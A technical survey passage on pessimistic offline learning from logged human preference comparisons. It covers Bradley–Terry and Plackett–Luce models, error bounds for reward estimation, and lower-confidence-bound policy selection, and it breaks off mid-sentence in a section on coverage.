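# Pessimism in offline learning from logged contextual comparisons

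## Choosing responses from a fixed log of comparisons

In offline learning from comparisons, a learner must decide how to respond to future requests using only a fixed record of past comparisons, with no way to collect more. Each comparison shows which of two or more responses to the same request a person liked best. The problem comes up mostly in training language models on human preferences. Pessimism is one way to handle it. A pessimistic learner ranks its options by a lower bound on how good they are, rather than by a best estimate, which is the obvious approach.

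*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes one such record from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

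Suppose a developer has tens of thousands of these records, can't collect any more, and has to train an assistant from them. The developer can fit any model to the records, but can't find out whether the advice about recent sources helped or hurt, or how a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa" would have done against the longer answer, unless the records happen to include that comparison.

### Contexts, policies and rewards

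The request is the *context*, written $x$, and each candidate answer is a *response*, written $y$. A *logged comparison* consists of a context, two or more responses to it, and the rater's choice. A *policy* $\pi$ assigns to each context a response or a probability distribution over responses, so a language model is itself a policy. The theory supposes that every response has a hidden score in its context, the *reward* $r^*(x,y)$, and that this score drives people's preferences. Some papers call it utility. The value of a policy is its expected reward when contexts come from a distribution $\rho$:

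$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big].$$

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) starts from this setting, known as a contextual bandit. Each context arrives independently, and the response does not affect which context comes next.

For example, suppose the long answer about Ramaphosa has reward 2, the correct name alone has reward 1, and "Jacob Zuma" has reward 0. On this one context, a policy that always gives the long answer has value 2, and a policy that picks one of the three at random has value 1.

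The *suboptimality* of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is the value of a *comparator policy* $\pi^{\dagger}$ minus the value of $\hat\pi$, or $J(\pi^{\dagger})-J(\hat\pi)$. The comparator is often the best policy, and against it the random policy above has suboptimality 1. Zhu and colleagues remark that their guarantee for a pessimistic learner also holds for any other comparator. This is useful when the best policy relies on responses that hardly occur in the log, because the learner may still match the best policy among those the log gives information about.

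The *reference policy*, by contrast, is a policy the developer already has, usually the one that produced the logged responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT model, it is a version of GPT-3 first trained to imitate answers written by people. Most of the comparisons in that project were between outputs of such models.

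### How rewards turn into choices

Nobody observes rewards, so the learner needs a rule that connects them to what raters do. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, with Bradley and Terry's formal treatment following in 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ a logistic function of the reward difference:

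$$\Pr(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal reward, each wins 50% of the time. The response with the higher reward wins 73% of the time if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 95% if it is 3. In the running case, where the gap is 1, a rater would choose the long answer over the bare name about 73 times in 100.

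Real raters are about this noisy. Those who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two independent raters who both follow the model with gap $g$ agree with probability $\sigma(g)^2+(1-\sigma(g))^2$, so if every pair had the same gap, 72.6% agreement would imply a gap of about 1.6.

People's preferences can violate the model. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that standard practice still assumes the model holds. Most of the theory of pessimism does too.

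Raters often rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT they ranked between 4 and 9 per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to such rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For $K$ responses, numbered in the order in which the rater placed them,

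$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\succ\cdots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The three answers have rewards 2, 1 and 0, so the long answer comes first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e+1)\approx 0.665$. Given that, the bare name beats "Jacob Zuma" for second place with probability $e/(e+1)\approx 0.731$. The full correct order therefore has probability about 0.49, the product of the two, while the exact reverse order has probability about 0.02. The probabilities of the three orders that put the long answer above the bare name add up to 0.731, which is also what Bradley–Terry gives for that pair alone, so the two models are consistent.

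Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response in a context doesn't change the probabilities in either formula, because each exponential gains the same factor $e^{c(x)}$, which cancels from the numerator and denominator. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would therefore produce the same choice probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, and no number of comparisons could distinguish the two cases. This doesn't matter for choosing a policy, because the constant raises the value of every policy by the same amount, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[c(x)]$, and leaves suboptimality unchanged. Developers and theorists therefore set the constant by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its rewards so that answers written by people averaged zero, and Zhu and colleagues require the parameters of their reward function to sum to zero. The constant causes difficulty only when a learner has to quantify its uncertainty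 about a single response on its own.

### Estimating the reward, then acting on it

Write $y_i^{w}$ for the response that won the $i$-th logged comparison and $y_i^{l}$ for the one that lost. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-likelihood of a candidate reward function $r$ is

$$\ell(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{w})-r(x_i,y_i^{l})\big).$$

The *maximum likelihood estimate* $\hat r$ is the reward function that maximizes this sum, and so makes the observed choices most probable. With only one pair of responses, if one won 73 of 100 comparisons against the other, the likelihood is highest where $\sigma$ of the reward gap equals 0.73, so the estimated gap is $\log(73/27)\approx 1$.

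Prompts to a language model rarely repeat, though, and hardly any pair comes up 100 times. The learner has to apply what it learns from one prompt to others, which it does by restricting the shape of $r$. Much of the theory uses a linear reward, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of numbers that describes the context and response together. Maximum likelihood then becomes ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences $\phi(x_i,y_i^{w})-\phi(x_i,y_i^{l})$. For a language model, $\phi$ can be the network's internal representation of the text, which has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, according to Liu and colleagues. Developers generally train the whole network, not only $\theta$. InstructGPT's reward model was a 6-billion-parameter language model with its output layer replaced by a single score, and the team fitted it to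 rankings for 33,000 prompts.

With $\hat r$ in hand, the second step looks like a formality. The *greedy policy* gives whatever response has the highest estimated reward:

$$\hat\pi(x)=\arg\max_{y}\hat r(x,y).$$

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so in practice a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability toward responses that score well under $\hat r$. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the same two steps for control tasks, where people compare short segments of recorded behaviour, a reward model learns from their choices, and an off-the-shelf offline algorithm then learns a policy from the recordings.

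### What an online learner could do instead

The study of learning from comparisons began largely with learners that choose which options to compare. In the *dueling bandit* problem, as described in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022), the learner picks two options in every round, sees which one wins, and uses the result to pick the next two. Dudík, Hofmann and Schapire (2015) added contexts in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. The learner has to explore and perform well at the same time, so researchers score it by *regret*, the reward it gives up over all its rounds. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) distinguishes average regret, which compares the best option with the mean of the two shown, from weak regret, which compares it with the better of the two. Showing a user the long answer next to "Jacob Zuma" gives an average regret of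 1 and a weak regret of 0. Average regret suits cases such as clinical trials, where the worse option does harm.

Offline suboptimality measures only the final policy, not what happened during data collection. But an offline learner cannot collect new comparisons to correct its mistakes, so a response it overrates stays overrated. An online learner that overrates a response will tend to show it again, see it lose, and lower its estimate. It can also choose comparisons that reduce its uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues point out that a purely exploratory learner would ask about the pair whose feature difference the past data covers worst. Online methods can therefore be optimistic about responses whose value is uncertain.

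Some work uses "offline" more loosely. In *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2023), the learner can choose the contexts on which it gets feedback. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies an intermediate case, where the developer has a fixed pool of generated answers and chooses which pairs to send to raters before seeing any labels. In the stricter setting of Zhu and colleagues, the contexts, pairs and labels are all fixed before learning starts.

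### Why developers work from fixed logs

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared offline and online data collection using a version of GPT-2. In the offline runs, raters judged only outputs of the original model. In the online runs, they also judged outputs of the policy as it changed, and the team kept retraining the reward model on the new labels. The two methods did equally well at continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, but online collection did better at summarization. When each method used 60,000 labels, raters preferred the online policy's summary on 64% of Reddit posts, according to the paper's results table (its introduction gives 71%). Results varied a good deal between training runs, so the exact margin is not reliable. The team's explanation was that once the policy changes, a reward model trained on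 the original model's outputs has to score quite different ones.

The same team still advised against fully online collection. It had combined labelling, reward training and policy training in one system, so any bug stopped everything, and it often didn't notice poor raters until their labels were in use. It recommended working in batches, which meant collecting labels, freezing the reward model, training the policy, and then collecting more labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used this approach, as did *Llama 2* (2023), for which Meta gathered over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

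The way labels are sold also leads developers to train on fixed logs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical contract with a labelling company as six weeks of weekly deliveries. He says that a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and that buyers must book raters for mathematics or code weeks ahead. Between deliveries, each training run uses a fixed log. AI judges weaken this argument somewhat because they have made new labels much cheaper, but many of their labels also reach developers as finished datasets. Methods that train a policy directly on logged comparisons are also still widely used in leading models because they are simple, although Lambert reads the evidence as showing that they perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning.

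### Where the recipe can fail

In the example with three answers, the log might contain thousands of comparisons between the long answer and the bare name, but only one involving "Jacob Zuma", against the bare name. By the Bradley–Terry formula, there is a 27% chance that the rater wrongly picked "Jacob Zuma". If so, "Jacob Zuma" has won every comparison it took part in, and the likelihood keeps rising as its estimated reward increases, so the estimate is infinite. Fang and colleagues give the general condition, due to Ford in 1957: the estimate is finite only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group contains an item that beat some item in the other. Capping the rewards makes the estimate finite, but "Jacob Zuma" still has the highest estimated reward.

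The greedy policy then gives every user the answer that the president is Jacob Zuma, with a suboptimality of 2. Averaged over the possible outcomes of that single comparison, the suboptimality is about 0.54, and more comparisons between the two good answers would not reduce it. The log has ample evidence that the long answer beats the bare name, so a learner that discounted "Jacob Zuma" for having been tried only once would have chosen the long answer, with zero suboptimality.

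Large reward models share information across prompts, so their estimates do not go to infinity in quite this way. But they must still score responses unlike any in the log, and a policy that maximizes the score will tend to choose responses that are scored too high. What else can go wrong when a learner picks its policy by estimated reward, and what must the log contain so that the learner can avoid it?

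## How accurately comparisons reveal rewards (2015 to 2023)

Discounting poorly tested responses requires knowing how wrong the reward estimates might be. When the estimates come from comparisons, their error depends on both which pairs people compared and how many comparisons they made.

### The comparison graph

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studied a simple version of the problem, with no contexts and $d$ items, each with its own reward. The pairs to compare are fixed before any rater votes. The items are the nodes of a graph, and each compared pair is an edge weighted by its share of the $n$ comparisons.

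The graph has to be connected. If it splits into two groups with no comparisons between them, the data cannot determine the rewards of one group relative to the other. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) note in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* that their lower bound on the error of unbiased estimators is then infinite.

For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the vector with 1 for one of the two items, −1 for the other, and 0 elsewhere. The *Laplacian* of the graph is the matrix

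$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^{\top}.$$

It provides a way to measure how far an estimate $\hat\theta$ is from the true rewards $\theta^*$:

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}^2=(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(z_i^{\top}(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the squared error in the estimated reward gap, averaged over the logged comparisons. It is a semi-norm rather than a norm because it is zero when the estimate is off by the same constant for every item.

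By this measure, maximum likelihood has an error of order $d/n$ for every connected graph, and no estimator can improve on that by more than a constant factor. But the measure weights each gap by how often the log contains it, so large errors on rare comparisons add little. Suppose 999 of 1,000 comparisons in the South African example are between the long answer and the bare name, and one is between the bare name and "Jacob Zuma". An estimate that gets the first gap right and the second wrong by 3 has a squared error of $9/1000$, even though it may rank "Jacob Zuma" first.

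The ordinary squared error, summed over the individual rewards, does depend on the graph. Shah and colleagues bound it by a constant times $d/(\mu_2 n)$, where $\mu_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian (the smallest is always zero). A bottleneck in the graph makes $\mu_2$ small. The largest possible value of $\mu_2$ is $2/(d-1)$, so the bound is at best of order $d^2/n$.

| Graph | Pairs compared | Worst-case squared error |
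|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every pair | order $d^2/n$ |
| Star | One item against each of the others | order $d^2/n$ |
| Path | Each item against the next in a line | between $d^3/n$ and $d^4/n$ |
| Barbell | Every pair within each half, plus one pair linking the halves | between $d^3/n$ and $d^4/n$ |

On a path, the gap between the two end items is the sum of $d-1$ smaller gaps, each estimated from its own small share of the data, so the errors add up. On a barbell, only one pair of items links the two halves, so all the information about how the halves compare comes from that pair. With 100 items, the upper bound is about 2,000 times as large for the path as for the complete graph. The star does as well as the complete graph up to a constant factor, so comparing every item with one fixed item is a reasonable design. In simulations, Shah and colleagues also found the lowest errors for the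 complete and star graphs and the highest for the path and barbell.

The log in the South African example is a path with very uneven weights. If only one of its $n$ comparisons involves "Jacob Zuma", $\mu_2$ is about $1.5/n$. Then $\mu_2 n$ stays near 1.5 however large the log grows, so the bound never shrinks.

### Rewards that are linear in features

With language models, where prompts rarely repeat, a graph of individual responses would consist of thousands of disconnected pairs. Zhu and colleagues link them through the linear reward $\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $z_i$ becomes the feature difference between the two responses in comparison $i$:

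$$z_i=\phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i'),\qquad \Sigma_{\mathcal D}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^{\top}.$$

This is the covariance matrix of feature differences (without subtracting their mean). With only one context and a separate feature for each response, it is the Laplacian. In general, it shows which directions in feature space the logged comparisons cover. For instance, if length is a feature but every logged pair consists of two answers of equal length, the log contains no direct evidence about whether people like long answers.

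The result assumes that no feature vector is longer than $L$, that $\theta^*$ is no longer than $B$, and that Bradley–Terry holds. The learner computes the maximum likelihood estimate among parameters of length at most $B$. Lemma 3.1 then states that for any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},$$

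where $C$ is a universal constant and $\gamma$ depends on $L$ and $B$. The small multiple $\lambda I$ of the identity matrix is there in case the log leaves some direction untested, which would make $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ impossible to invert. When $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is invertible, $\lambda$ can be zero, and the bound is of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/(\gamma^2 n)}$. Four times as many comparisons halve it. Greater confidence costs little, because going from $\delta=0.1$ to $\delta=0.001$ adds only 4.6 to $d$.

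The lemma describes how the error scales, but is of little use as an error bar for a real reward model. With LLaMA's 4,096 features, 33,000 comparisons and $LB=1$, the square root is about 3.4 before multiplying by $C$. No two rewards can differ by more than 2 when $LB=1$, so the bound allows a typical error larger than any possible gap between rewards.

### Why the bound holds

The proof compares how steeply the loss rises away from the true parameter with how far label noise can shift its minimum. Let $\ell$ be the average negative log-likelihood, which $\hat\theta$ minimizes, and let $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$. We only need to consider the case where $\lambda=0$ and $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is invertible.

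*Curvature.* The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is

$$\nabla^2\ell(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(\theta^{\top}z_i)\,z_iz_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma'(t)=\sigma(t)\big(1-\sigma(t)\big)=\frac{1}{2+e^{t}+e^{-t}} .$$

It depends on which pairs are in the log, but not on which response won. Each reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$, so a reward gap $\theta^{\top}z_i$ is at most $2LB$ in size. The factor $\sigma'$ is smallest at that extreme, where it equals $\gamma$. The loss therefore curves at least as much as $\gamma\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ everywhere between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$, and

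$$\ell(\hat\theta)\ \ge\ \ell(\theta^*)+\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}^2 .$$

Since $\hat\theta$ minimizes the loss, $\ell(\hat\theta)\le\ell(\theta^*)$, which leaves $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}^2\le-\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^{\top}\Delta$.

*Noise.* With infinite data the gradient at the truth would be zero. With finite data it is

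$$\nabla\ell(\theta^*)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i z_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the outcome of comparison $i$ (1 if the first response won, 0 if not) minus its true probability. These terms average zero, never exceed 1 in size, and are independent from one comparison to the next. The right way to measure the gradient is with the inverse matrix, because directions that the log tests often also collect more noise. A short calculation gives

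$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}^2\ \le\ \frac{1}{4n}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}z_i=\frac{d}{4n}.$$

The $1/4$ is the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, and the average on the right equals $d$, the number of features, for any log. A concentration inequality then shows that the squared norm is at most a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$ with probability $1-\delta$.

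*Cauchy–Schwarz.* The two parts combine through

$$-\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^{\top}\Delta\ \le\ \|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}} .$$

Dividing both sides by $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}$ gives $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}\le\tfrac{2}{\gamma}\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}$, which is the lemma. For positive $\lambda$, the extra term $\lambda B^2$ appears because $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$ are at most $2B$ apart.

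The argument requires the outcomes to be independent given the pairs. Fang and colleagues note that this kind of theory also implicitly assumes that the choice of what to compare is unrelated to the rewards, and that the two may be linked in real data.

### The cost of a wide reward range

The main text of the paper gives $\gamma$ with $LB$ in the exponents, while the proof in its appendix has $2LB$:

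$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-2LB}+e^{2LB}} .$$

The appendix is right, because two rewards that each lie between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by $2LB$. For $LB=5$, the main text's $\gamma$ is about 0.0066, nearly 150 times too large. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the inverse, $\kappa=1/\gamma$, and its bound on $\kappa$ also contains $2LB$.

The constant $\gamma$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the better response wins when the reward gap is as wide as it can be. For $LB=1$, the widest gap is 2, the better response wins 88% of the time, and $\gamma\approx0.105$. For $LB=5$, the widest gap is 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and $\gamma\approx0.000045$. A log of ordinary size would contain no such upset, and without one, a gap of 10 is hard to distinguish from a gap of 12 or 20. Shah and colleagues show that if the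 rewards can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case error is unbounded.

Because $\gamma$ is squared in the lemma, going from $LB=1$ to $LB=5$ multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee by more than five million. One reason to think this overstates the problem is that the proof allows for full-sized noise everywhere, although a nearly certain outcome has almost no variance. In large samples, maximum likelihood theory bounds the squared error at no more than about $d/(\gamma n)$. This bound has only one factor of $\gamma$, so the multiplier falls to about 2,300, which is still large.

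The other reason is that $\gamma$ describes the most lopsided pair possible, and a log may contain few such pairs. The agreement among InstructGPT's raters suggests a typical gap of about 1.6, where $\sigma'$ is about 0.14. A log of closely matched responses can therefore be much more informative than the worst case suggests, at least about responses of similar quality.

Online learners can choose to compare closely matched options. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that $\kappa$ can exceed 22,028 and removes the dependence on it by gradually narrowing the algorithm's questions to such options. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) also relies on collecting new feedback. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the exponential factor by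 measuring regret in preferences rather than rewards and adding an exploration bonus. Because these methods collect new comparisons, they don't help a developer who has to learn from a log already full of one-sided ones.

### Rankings of several responses

When a rater ranks $K$ responses, the learner can fit the full Plackett–Luce likelihood or split the ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fit Bradley–Terry as if each pair were a separate comparison. The InstructGPT team used the pairwise method.

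Splitting a ranking into pairs uses the wrong probability model. Suppose a rater ranks the long answer first, the bare name second and "Jacob Zuma" third. Splitting treats this as three independent wins. But unlike a ranking, three independent comparisons can form a cycle, in which the long answer beats the bare name, the bare name beats "Jacob Zuma", and "Jacob Zuma" beats the long answer. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a cycle in either direction would occur about 13% of the time.

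The estimate still converges to the true reward, because Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry assign the same probabilities to any single pair. The true reward therefore minimizes the expected loss for every pair, and so also for the sum. Splitting a ranking into pairs does, however, ignore the correlation between those pairs.

For $n$ rankings, Zhu and colleagues define $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ as the average over all pairs in all rankings. Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the error of the full likelihood by

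$$C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},$$

with an even smaller $\gamma$, of order $e^{-4LB}$. Theorem 4.2 bounds the error of splitting by the same expression without $K^4$, and with the $\gamma$ of the pairwise case. Taken at face value, this would make splitting far better, since $K^4$ is 256 for rankings of four and 6,561 for rankings of nine.

The paper attributes the difference to a loose analysis of the full likelihood, and earlier results support this explanation. Raters who rank more responses provide more information, so the error should fall as $K$ grows. Hajek and colleagues showed that, for separate items assigned to raters at random, the squared error for a given number of rankings falls roughly in proportion to $1/K$. Both the full likelihood and splitting achieve this rate up to a logarithmic factor. Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning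 from Comparisons and Choices*, similarly found that full rankings of $K$ items cut the required sample size by a factor of $K$, in a model where users with similar tastes share structure. These results don't directly cover Zhu and colleagues' linear rewards, but they make a true penalty of $K^4$ very implausible.

Theorem 4.3 compares the two estimators in large samples, where the bounds' loose constants no longer matter. Both have errors that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ and are approximately normal. The full likelihood has variance $\mathcal I^{-1}/n$, where $\mathcal I$ is the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the loss. Splitting has variance

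$$\frac1n\,H^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[GG^{\top}]\,H^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the expected curvature of the split loss and $G$ is the gradient contributed by one ranking. The middle factor includes the correlations between pairs that share a response. By standard theory this variance is at least as large as that of the full likelihood.

The difference can be worked out by hand when all $K$ responses have equal reward. The information in one ranking is then proportional to $K-(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K)$ for the full likelihood and to $3K(K-1)/(4(K+1))$ for splitting. The first quantity also appears in Hajek and colleagues' lower bound. Dividing each quantity by its value at $K=2$, which is $\tfrac12$ for both, gives the number of separate comparisons that one ranking is equivalent to.

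| Responses ranked | Pairs after splitting | Worth with full likelihood | Worth with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 separate comparisons | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 separate comparisons | 10.8 |

So splitting into pairs loses about 6% of the information in a ranking of four and 12% in a ranking of nine. The larger danger is treating the pairs as independent comparisons. For a ranking of nine, which gives 36 pairs, this would overstate the amount of data by a factor of more than three and make the learner's error bars too narrow.

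Zhu and colleagues' simulation agrees with the direction of these figures. They drew features and true parameters from a three-dimensional normal distribution, generated between 10 and 500 rankings, and fitted both estimators for $K=4$ and $K=9$. Both converged, but the full likelihood had the smaller error, by a wider margin for $K=9$. However, the rankings came from the Plackett–Luce model, which favours the full likelihood most. People may rank nine responses less consistently than they compare two. Both Shah and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven options.

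Han and Xu (2023) extended the large-sample comparison in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*. They proved that estimates from the full likelihood, from a version that uses only the top choices, and from splitting are all approximately normal, even when the comparisons vary in size and are spread unevenly over the items. They present the choice as a trade-off between statistical efficiency and computation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that developers still often convert rankings into pairwise labels, but Lambert names the Starling 7B and 34B models as early examples of training with a Plackett–Luce loss. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), on learning rewards for robots, criticizes splitting for discarding the joint structure of a ranking.

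### Comparisons against numerical scores

A developer could also ask raters for scores. Shah and colleagues found that the error scales the same way with the number of items and judgments in both formats, and that only the constants differ, even though a score seems to contain much more information than a comparison, which yields at most one bit. The better format therefore depends on how noisy people are when they score and when they compare.

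However, the constants hide the effect of $\gamma$. When raters report a noisy number for the difference between two items, Shah and colleagues' bound holds however large the rewards are. Raters can measure a wide gap this way as easily as a narrow one, but if they only compare the items, a wide gap shows little more than that one side always wins. Theorists first developed pessimism for this easier kind of log, in which each response comes with a numerical reward.

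## Lower confidence bounds for logged rewards (2021)

When a log records a numerical reward for every response, the learner can estimate each response's mean reward by averaging its logged rewards. Suppose there is one context and 21 responses, and every reward is 0 or 1, such as whether a user marked the response as helpful. One response has a true mean reward of 0.7 and appears in the log 10,000 times. The other twenty have a true mean of 0.3 and appear twice each.

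The good response's average will almost certainly fall between 0.68 and 0.72. A poor response earns a 1 both times, and so has a perfect average, with probability $0.3^2=0.09$. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is $1-0.91^{20}\approx 0.85$. The greedy policy therefore picks a poor response about 85% of the time, and its expected suboptimality is 0.34. As in the South African example, more records of the good response would not help.

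In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved that for every log size from 500 up, there is a problem in which the best response makes up over 90% of the log and the greedy policy still has an expected suboptimality of almost 0.3.

### Choosing by the lower bound

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from each average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded rewards is likely to stray from the true mean. It gives the penalty

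$$b(y)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2N(y)}},$$

where $A$ is the number of responses and $N(y)$ is how often $y$ appears in the log. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every response's true mean is within $b(y)$ of its average $\hat r(y)$. So $\hat r(y)-b(y)$ is a lower confidence bound, and the pessimistic learner picks the response for which it is highest. For $\delta=0.05$, the example gives:

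| Response | Times logged | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.018 | 0.68 |
| Poor response, two 1s | 2 | 1.00 | 1.297 | −0.30 |
| Poor response, one 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.297 | −0.80 |

With only two records, even a perfect average has a lower bound below zero, the lowest possible reward. Another response would need 34 rewards of 1 in a row to overtake the good response, and a response with a mean of 0.3 has about a 2 in $10^{18}$ chance of that. An optimistic learner, which adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, would always pick a poor response here, because even a poor response with two rewards of 0 would have an upper bound of 1.30, compared with 0.72 for the good response.

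### Three sources of suboptimality

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explained why this works by splitting suboptimality into three terms. They studied decisions made over several steps, but a contextual bandit needs only the one-step version. Let $q$ be the score that the learner maximizes, which is $\hat r$ for the greedy learner and $\hat r-b$ for the pessimistic one. Then

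$$J(\pi^{\dagger})-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\dagger}}[r^*-q]}_{\text{error on the comparator}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\dagger}}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[q]}_{\text{optimization error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[q-r^*]}_{\text{error on the learned policy}} .$$

This is an identity, since everything involving $q$ cancels. The optimization error is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $q$.

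The error on the learned policy hurts the greedy learner. If the learner had fixed its policy before seeing the log, this term would be zero in expectation, since each average reward is an unbiased estimate. But the learner picks a response because its average is high, and a response with few records often has a high average by luck. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. When a poor response in the example has a perfect record, the three terms are about $0$, $-0.3$ and $0.7$, which add up to the loss of 0.4.

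For the pessimistic learner, this term cannot be positive as long as the confidence bounds hold, because $q$ is then never above the true reward. Only the error on the comparator remains. There, $r^*-q=(r^*-\hat r)+b$, which is at most $2b$, so

$$J(\pi^{\dagger})-J(\hat\pi)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\dagger}}[b(x,y)].$$

In the example, this guarantees a suboptimality of at most 0.037 (the actual value is zero). The other responses affect the guarantee only through the logarithm in $b$. With 20,000 poor responses instead of twenty, the bound would rise to 0.052.

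The argument is short enough that Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give it in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and they say they believe it was folklore. Before Jin and colleagues, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) had shown in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* that a conservative update can, in certain settings, find approximately the best policy within the region that the log explores. Jin and colleagues showed more generally that any penalty works if it bounds the estimation error everywhere with high probability. Their lower bound for linear problems shows that no method can avoid the error caused by uncertainty about the best policy, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

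With linear rewards, their penalty is

$$b(x,y)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(x,y)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(x,y)},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i,y_i)\phi(x_i,y_i)^{\top},$$

where $\beta$ sets the confidence level. It is large when a response's features point in a direction that the log rarely contains, so a response that never appears can still have a small penalty if similar ones are common. The matrix $\Lambda$ contains the features of individual responses, whereas the matrix for comparisons contains feature differences.

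### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

The guarantee of Jin and colleagues makes no assumption about what the log covers, but it is only useful if the penalty on the comparator is small. Rashidinejad and colleagues turned this into a condition on the log. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the probability that a record contains context $x$ and response $y$. The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the largest density ratio

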